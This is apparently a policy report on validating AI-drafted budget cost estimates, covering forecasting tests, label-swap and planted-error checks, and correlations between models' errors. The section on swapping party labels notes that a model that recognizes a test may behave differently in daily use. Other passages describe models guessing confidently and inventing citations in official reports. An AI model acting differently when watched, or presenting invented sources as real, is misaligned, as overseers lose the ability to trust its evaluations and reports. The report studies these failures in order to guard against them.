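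Excess error = (forecast probability − true probability)²

In one test, 24 AI models forecast events in a strategy game, learned one true fact about what happened later, and forecast again. Their second forecasts had an average excess error of 0.119, equivalent to missing the true probability by about 34 percentage points. None of the models beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games. That rule had an excess error of 0.064, equivalent to a miss of about 25 points.

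When a fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but they misjudged how far to move them. This is a serious weakness for budget analysis, because most analysts can already tell that a longer application form will reduce take-up of a benefit, and the cost estimate depends on whether take-up falls by 2 points or 20.

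The models did better when the mechanism was simple. In a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people, Lee and colleagues asked how many new infections there would be if 25, 50 or 90 percent of the population received a vaccine that cut the risk from each exposure by 95 percent. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But when asked how the epidemic would develop without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat standard textbook equations. A language model may therefore be more useful if it runs the equations than if it estimates the answer directly, and the same is probably true of running tax models.

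Lee and colleagues also found two errors that could matter for long projections. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56 percent of the time, instead of the expected 25 percent. The models underestimated growth, both in the game and in historical measles cases in the United States. In a city simulation, they gave rare events an average probability of 5 to 30 percent, depending on the model, when the true average was 1.5 percent. A similar error about bank failures would greatly inflate the expected cost of deposit insurance.

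These results probably understate what current AI can do. Lee and colleagues generally ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings and without the searches and repeated runs that contest winners use. More capable models also did better on most of the tests. A strategy game is a questionable substitute for a real policy such as a tax law, but the simulations are among the few tests in which anyone knows the true effect of a change.

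### An estimate of what AI laws would cost

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, March 2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is one of the few published attempts to use language models to estimate the cost of real policies. It covers two California privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced AI. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate how many hours the company would need to comply.

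| Requirement | Official estimate (hours per company) | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Privacy risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Opt-outs from automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 380 (Grok), 1,140 (Claude) |

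California's economists valued an hour of work on risk assessments at $56.40 and counted 52,326 businesses subject to the privacy law. If all of them had to do the assessments, the total cost in the first year would be $354 million using the official estimate of 120 hours per business, and $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion using the hours estimated by Claude and Grok.

Rinehart concludes that agencies may be systematically underestimating the burden of AI rules, though he calls the estimates "heroic" and treats them as a gut check. His ten-year dollar totals appear to be about ten times too high. California estimated that risk assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, or less than $0.8 billion over ten years, but Rinehart gives $4.4 billion to $7 billion. The totals he derives from the chatbots' estimates of hours seem to contain the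 same error, so the ratio between the chatbot and official totals is unaffected. For the same number of businesses, the estimates from Claude and Grok are about six times the official ones.

The experiment can't show whether the official or chatbot estimates were more accurate, because Rinehart did not compare any of them with the hours companies actually spent. The official estimates are a poor benchmark. He cites a government audit of 200 official paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The chatbots' estimates are no more reliable. For the federal rule, they ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, which is too wide a range to judge the official estimate of 333 hours.

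The prompt may also have raised the models' estimates. It asked them to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company, who has every reason to describe the work as burdensome, and they may have done the same. Trade groups had told the government that its estimate for the federal rule was far too low, and the models might have learned from similar complaints in their training data. Asking the same models to act as a regulator would have been an easy way to check whether the role affected their estimates. All three models now have much more capable successors, but a newer model given the same role could have the same bias.

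There seem to be no published results from 2026 that compare AI estimates with the later costs of enacted laws or with the measured costs and benefits of regulations. Agencies considering AI for this work have to rely on evidence from related tasks.

### Invented references and confident guesses

Official analysis also depends on many small facts, and language models can make errors in them that are hard to notice. In May 2025, the White House's Make America Healthy Again commission published *The MAHA Report* on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. Some of the report's web links contained markers typical of text from OpenAI's tools. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report with a corrected version.

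The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar problem in Australia that year. The government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. A university researcher noticed that the review cited nonexistent academic papers. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

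The Australian department said that the corrections did not change the review's recommendations. This offers limited reassurance, because recommendations that stay the same when their sources are removed cannot have depended much on those sources. In both countries, outsiders found the errors after publication, although checking whether a cited paper exists takes a few minutes.

Language models also sometimes guess when they don't have the answer. Suppose an analyst asks two models the same 100 factual questions, and each answers 80 correctly. Of the other 20, the first model answers 12 wrongly and declines to answer 8, so the analyst has 92 answers and can't tell which 12 are wrong. The second answers only one wrongly and declines to answer 19, so the analyst knows which 19 facts to look up elsewhere.

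A model that gives slightly fewer correct answers than another, but indicates when it can't answer, may be the better choice for a budget office. Both models should be more accurate if they can look up each fact, as long as they read their sources correctly.

### Evidence that would count for ten-year estimates

The contests show that AI systems can weigh news, base rates and probabilities about as well as skilled people, which would help with budget estimates. But a contest forecaster can often do well by expecting things to stay as they are. Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Budget analysts have to predict how people will respond when Congress deliberately changes the status quo, and their estimates have to cover ten years in which much else may change.

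Forecasters can also fail badly when events have little precedent. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, that year. AI solved one within months. Alexander describes a run of forecasts that underestimated AI's progress, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation than it would be for a single miss. Similar errors could affect ten-year budget projections, which now depend partly on how AI will affect wages, profits and productivity.

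The most direct evidence that an AI system is skilled at policy analysis would come from predicting the results of randomized trials of policies. If a government gives a benefit to some applicants by lottery, for example, the difference in outcomes between winners and losers shows what the benefit changed. An AI system that predicted many such differences before publication, and did so more accurately than experts, would have shown that it can estimate the effects of policies in addition to forecasting events.

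Researchers could also test a model on new programs by having it predict take-up and first-year spending for each one Congress creates, then comparing its predictions with Treasury records and CBO's estimates. For the hypothetical $2,000 benefit, they would check whether actual take-up was closer to the model's figure or to CBO's 60 percent. Separating skill from luck would take dozens of programs, and Congress doesn't create many of that size in a year. States and other countries could supply more cases.

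A model that predicts a program's first-year take-up well might still be wrong about later years. People learn about a program slowly, companies find ways around a tax, and agencies rewrite their rules, as the Treasury did with the credits for leased electric vehicles. Researchers could partly address this by testing models on older policies that ran for ten years or more, but a language model's training data may include how those policies turned out.

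## How AI-drafted analysis could be validated

An agency can test an AI-drafted cost estimate without waiting ten years to see what the law costs. It can rerun the analysis, have people estimate the same bill's cost independently, change details that should not affect the result, plant errors to see whether reviewers find them, or compare estimates from several models. Each test detects some errors and misses others, and the tests differ greatly in cost.

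### Rerunning the code and the model

The simplest test is to rerun the code on the same data and see whether it produces the same number. For the toy score of a $2,000 benefit, a rerun would confirm that 10 million eligible people and 60 percent take-up produce a total of $120 billion. It would expose a faulty formula, a result the AI system invented, or a figure someone later changed by hand. It would not show whether 60 percent is a good estimate. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), Britain's guide to quality in official analysis, uses "verification" for checking that an analysis meets its own specification and "validation" for checking that it suits its purpose.

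Running the AI system again is a different test from rerunning its code, because the system may write different code each time. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that results varied between runs even with identical settings. It recommends many runs, using models from at least two providers, though it tested only one task and did not let the models correct their code. Repeated runs show whether a published figure is typical of the system, but a model with a consistent pessimistic bias could produce a figure that is too low every time.

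An agency can also test whether it has explained its method well enough. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving AI analysts a published specification and measuring how much they still disagree. For example, a budget office could give five AI analysts its explanation of an estimate, without the result. If their totals ranged from $95 billion to $140 billion, the explanation would have left important choices open. The test works equally well for estimates written by people.

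### What outsiders can rerun now

Outsiders can already run some of the Congressional Budget Office's models. In its April 2026 transparency plan, CBO counted 25 collections of code on GitHub. They include models of the Social Security trust funds, temporary increases in Medicare's payments to doctors, and oil sales from the national reserve. CBO also plans working papers on its methods, including one on how the 2025 tax and spending law affects how many hours people work. It publishes details of its models "when practicable" and says it must balance transparency against answering Congress on time.

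Critics say these parts are not enough to reproduce a score. libertylensecon calls the new code real progress but points out that outsiders cannot trace an estimate from the published models to the final number. For example, a reader can run the tariff model but cannot see how its results feed into CBO's wider projections. The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) has not followed CBO's example, so outsiders could not rerun the score of a major tax bill, whether a person or an AI system had drafted the estimate.

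Members of Congress have regularly introduced the CBO Show Your Work Act since 2017. Representative Warren Davidson's January 2025 version would require CBO to publish the models, data-preparation code, inputs and assumptions behind its estimates, according to congress.wiki. Where the law forbids releasing data, CBO would have to list the variables, give summary statistics if allowed, and say whom to contact for access. The congress.wiki summary lists no progress since the bill's introduction. It gives extra work for CBO and the risk that individuals could be identified in the data as drawbacks. libertylensecon wants Congress to extend the bill to JCT.

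To make an AI-drafted score reproducible, an agency would also have to publish the prompts, the exact model version and the runs the analyst rejected. Current record-keeping rules may let agencies discard some of this material.

### Scoring the same bill twice

In blind parallel scoring, one team scores a bill without AI while another uses an AI draft, and neither sees the other's work until both have finished. The teams are kept separate because an analyst who has seen another estimate may find reasons to stay close to it.

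Suppose the first team's total for the $2,000 benefit is $120 billion and the second team's is $98 billion. A comparison shows that the teams disagree only on take-up, which the second team put at 49 percent. It doesn't show which team is right, but both can then look for the reason for the difference. The AI draft may have missed a provision for automatic enrollment, or the human team may have relied on an outdated study.

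One bill cannot reveal a consistent difference between the two methods. The number of bills needed to detect an average difference *d*, when individual differences have a standard deviation of *s*, is about:

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

If the Congressional Budget Office scored 45 of its roughly 900 bills a year both with and without AI drafting, and the differences had a standard deviation of 8 percent, it could detect an average gap of about 3.3 percent within a year, without waiting for any outcomes. That gap is 2.8 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of bills. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Britain's tax authority already has a small team that independently reviews a sample of the department's most important models, though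 it does not produce second estimates.

Parallel scoring misses errors that people and AI share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three language models with those of people on Metaculus. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, people and models tended to be too high or too low on the same topics (correlation 0.87). Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training text. This is weak evidence, because there were only five topics and the pattern disappeared in later questions. Still, an analyst and a model relying on the same optimistic studies of take-up could easily agree on a figure that is too high.

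### Waiting for outcomes

Comparing estimates with what happened is the most direct test, but it needs many cases. The table applies the same formula to the errors in a set of scores.

| Standard deviation of errors | Cases needed to detect a 1 percent bias | Cases needed to detect a 2 percent bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 71 | 18 |
| 10 percent | 784 | 196 |
| 20 percent | 3,136 | 784 |

With errors of 10 percent, an agency would need 196 scores with known outcomes to detect a bias of 2 percent. If it could establish 20 outcomes a year, that would take almost ten years, and it would have replaced the AI system long before then. Some errors are much larger than the table assumes. The estimated cost of the 2022 clean vehicle credits rose about 14-fold, and an error of that size could dominate any average, so testers would have to limit the influence of such cases.

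Representative Andy Barr's CBO Scoring Accountability Act would require some of these comparisons. According to the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, CBO would have to review the actual budgetary effects of major laws, using data that federal agencies would have to supply, and explain to Congress any difference of more than 10 percent from its original estimate. The foundation supports the bill but admits the reviews could be difficult because many things affect both the estimates and the results.

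Analysts could learn a lot from such reviews about why particular estimates failed. The 10 percent threshold, however, would be almost useless for detecting bias. If errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent and no bias, about 32 percent of laws will exceed the threshold by chance, compared with about 33 percent if there is a bias of 2 percent. Congress would learn more from the average error, including its direction, than from the number of laws over the threshold.

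An agency can start collecting this evidence before it delegates anything. It could have an AI system score each new bill, store the result without anyone looking at it, and publish only the human estimate. Years later, the agency could compare both estimates with the outcome, avoiding the hindsight problem of back-tests.

### Swapping party labels

Testing for political slant can take much less time. The tester gives an AI system the same bill twice, once with a Democratic sponsor and once with a Republican one, and compares the two cost estimates. The tester does not need to know the bill's actual cost, and most of the error cancels out because the bill is the same. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3 percent, 18 bills are enough to detect an average effect of 2 percent.

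The same cancellation hides any slant that does not depend on the label. An estimate can be written as:

estimate = true cost + policy slant + label effect

Both versions of the bill contain the same policy slant, so it cancels out when the tester subtracts one version's score from the other's. The table shows two hypothetical models scoring the $120 billion benefit.

| Model | Democratic sponsor | Republican sponsor | Difference |
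|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the sponsor's party | $117 billion | $123 billion | $6 billion |
| Expects low take-up for every cash benefit | $104 billion | $104 billion | None |

The model that predicts low take-up passes the test, although it understates the cost by 13 percent. If one party proposes most cash benefits, that party's bills will look cheaper than they are.

To find this kind of slant, testers have to change the policy itself. They could ask the model how much it would cost to create the benefit and, separately, how much a government that already paid it would save by ending it. The two figures should be similar. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied the same principle to pairs of opposite statements. If a model accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", testers can tell without an answer key that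 it is wrong about one of them. In the paper's tests of models' written answers, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false statements that two models both accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. But this method would miss a consistent error, such as an estimate of $104 billion for both creating and ending the benefit.

The person requesting the estimate may matter as much as the bill's sponsor. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models gave more conservative answers to a self-described Republican. The answers shifted in a similar way, but less, when the user claimed to work at a conservative or liberal think tank. Testers should therefore also swap the name of the requesting office. They should also make the request look like ordinary agency work, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in daily use. When Törnberg and Schimmel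 asked the models who was probably sending the survey questions, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic.

Including a version with no label also helps, because without it a tester could see that two labels led to different estimates but not which label had moved the estimate. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models judge a text with and without being told who wrote it. There appears to be no published label-swap test of budget scores, although it would be one of the least expensive tests to run.

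### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Planted errors can test both human and AI reviewers. Britain's energy department already trains its analysts using a model with planted errors.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. An AI-drafted budget score that leaves out an exemption contains the same kind of error.

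Litvak did not measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the planted errors. Some of the other comments may have been correct, but a person would have had to read about 70 comments per paper to check.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of both error detection and false positives in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the reviewers clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent. The table shows the share of errors that four reviewers caught in the astrophysics papers. The first three used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7.

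| Reviewer | Citation errors | Numerical errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a one-sentence prompt | 9 percent | 56 percent | 37 percent |
| Model with detailed instructions | 21 percent | 79 percent | 53 percent |
| Model with detailed instructions that can run code and fetch papers | 27 percent | 91 percent | 61 percent |
| Skepthical, a system that always retrieves the cited papers | 47 percent | 80 percent | 71 percent |

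Letting the model run code helped it check numbers, and requiring a system to read the cited papers helped it check citations. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, had no such advantage on machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature. Budget estimates often rest on less widely known agency records and program evaluations, so an AI reviewer would probably need to open every source. Even after reading the cited papers, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics.

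Reviewers can also use the results to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70 percent, and find 21 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 21 / 0.70 = 30 of them, and about nine remain. But catching 14 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 48 to 85 percent, so anywhere from four to 23 real errors could remain. Litvak considers a similar correction and warns that it breaks down for error types that no reviewer ever catches.

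Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to spot that the models found nearly all of them, which would have made the AI reviewers look better than they are.

### Comparing several models

Agreement between models, like agreement between rival scores, can mislead because the models may share mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the typical error by only 18 percent, because √(0.6 + 0.4/5) is about 0.82. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it by 55 percent.

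Agreement among the models can also make their average look more certain than it is. Suppose five models each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.6. The standard deviation among their estimates will be only about 6.3 percent. An analyst who assumed that the errors were independent would calculate a typical error of 6.3 / √5, or 2.8 percent, for the average. The true figure is 8.2 percent, about three times as large. Any bias that all five models share would add to that error, and averaging would not reduce it.

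Several recent studies have measured these correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *k* correlated ones is:

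*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is the study closest to budget work. It tested 15 open models on questions about quantities that people can usually only estimate. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7 percent.

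Fortuna and Bertalanič also had copies of a model discuss their answers for three rounds, which reduced disagreement by 93 percent but barely improved accuracy. An official who watched AI agents debate a take-up rate and converge on 60 percent would therefore learn very little about whether that figure was right. The models tested were small and came within about a factor of three of the right answer at most 34 percent of the time.

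Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models from 2024 on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. This figure probably overstates how much the models share reasoning. Each error is the gap between a forecast and the same yes-or-no outcome, so even forecasters who reason independently will have correlated errors.

| Study | Task | Correlation of errors | Reduction in typical error from averaging five models |
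|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent models) | Any | 0 | 55 percent |
| Kohli | Judging pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 28 percent |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 18 percent |
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 10 percent |

The last column is calculated from the correlations; the studies did not measure it. Many of the models are out of date, but newer ones will not necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

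Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. If both models wrongly accept a share *p* of false statements, the share that both accept is:

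*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models each err on 20 percent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong on 9.8 percent of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. A more accurate second model can be more useful than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

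Combining different models can still improve an estimate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five AI forecasts on 113 questions, and the best one used four different models. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy, but removing it would have hurt the combination most because its forecasts were less like the others. The benefit was small, at 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, and the researchers did not calculate how much of it could be due to chance.

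Disagreement among models is probably more useful for checking an analysis than agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, 87 percent of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. A budget analyst should therefore read the reasons behind an unusual estimate before averaging it with the others.

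An analyst can also make AI agents disagree on purpose, as Miao and colleagues did by giving them opposing beliefs. A budget office could have one copy of a model argue for low take-up and another for high take-up, then check which studies each left out.

### Who is responsible for the checks

The British guide divides responsibility for an analysis among four roles. The commissioner asks for the work and accepts it. The analyst designs it, carries it out and does the first checks. The assurer checks it independently, and the approver examines the evidence from the analyst and the assurer and signs off. One person can hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. A team can fill a role, but one individual has to be accountable for it. An AI system could therefore do much of the analyst's or assurer's work, but a person would still have to answer for it.

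The Government Analysis Function wants the amount of checking to depend on the stakes, the complexity of the work and how new the method is. It treats most AI models as "black boxes" whose workings people cannot easily see. For these, it puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts' checks of the output, and suggests automatic tests for unexpected behavior. Analysts should keep a log of who made each assumption, why, and who approved it. If they had too little time for proper checks, they should say so in the statement that accompanies the analysis.

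These rules fit AI-drafted scores quite well, except that an assurer who relies on the same language model as the analyst would tend to miss the same errors, despite being formally independent. CBO, which is still developing its rules on AI, could require the assurer to use a different model, though the measured correlations suggest that this would only partly solve the problem.

### A possible order of checks for one score

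Suppose an AI system drafts the score of the $2,000 benefit. The table sets out one workable order of checks, with invented hours.

| Check | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write down a plausible range for each main input before seeing the AI draft | Analyst | 1.5 |
| Run the system several times, run a second developer's model, and save all the results | Analyst | 0.5 |
| Rerun the code and work out a rough total by hand | Analyst | 0.5 |
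| Swap the sponsor's party and the requesting office | Analyst | 0.5 |
| Compare the draft with the bill, section by section, looking for omissions | Assurer | 1.5 |
| Read the sources for the inputs that affect the total most | Assurer | 2.5 |
| Review the record and sign | Approver | 1.0 |
| Total | | 8.0 |

The analyst has to estimate a range for the inputs before seeing the draft's figures, because an estimate made afterwards would not be blind. This step is a small version of parallel scoring that covers only the inputs. The quick automatic checks come next, so that a bad draft goes back before anyone spends hours on it. A person then compares the draft with the bill, because AI reviewers are weak at noticing what is missing.

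The analyst should sign the list of assumptions, the assurer should sign the record of checks, and the approver, perhaps the head of the unit, should sign the score. An analyst who cannot defend an assumption, such as 60 percent take-up, without quoting the AI system should not sign the list.

The agency also needs to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. For instance, if the analyst wrote down a take-up range of 55 to 65 percent and the system proposed 49 percent, the rule might require a person to estimate take-up from scratch. Without such a rule, staff under pressure could explain away almost any result.

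### Whether the checks cost more than AI saves

These checks could use up all the time that AI saves. In the earlier example, an estimate took 40 hours without AI and 28 hours with it, before any extra checking. Eight more hours of checking would bring the total to 36, which would let CBO publish 11 percent more estimates than it could without AI, or about 349 a quarter instead of 314. That is slightly fewer than the 356 it needs to stop its queue from growing. A full blind parallel score of every bill would bring the total to 68 hours per estimate, far more than the 40 hours needed without AI.

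An agency could do better by checking important bills more thoroughly than minor ones. If the largest fifth of bills got 20 extra hours each and the rest got four, the average estimate would take 35.2 hours and the agency would produce about 357 a quarter, just enough to keep the queue steady. Scoring 45 bills a year in parallel would then add an average of two hours per estimate and lower output to about 338 a quarter.

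Testing the AI system itself takes fewer hours per estimate because one set of results applies to many estimates. If tests using label swaps and planted errors took 900 hours and the agency produced 900 estimates a year, testing would take one hour per estimate. But the agency would have to repeat the tests for every new version of the model, so four versions a year would raise this to four hours per estimate. It could keep each version longer, but then it would be using an older and probably less accurate model.

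Only part of this effort should be attributed to using AI. Nobody routinely plants errors in human drafts or has two teams score the same bill, so no one knows how well human estimates would do on these tests. If the checks also caught mistakes that CBO now publishes, they might be worth doing even if AI saved no time.

Checking an AI's estimate of an input such as take-up can take as long as making the estimate. For such inputs, the agency may as well have a person make the estimate and use AI to write the code and the explanation.
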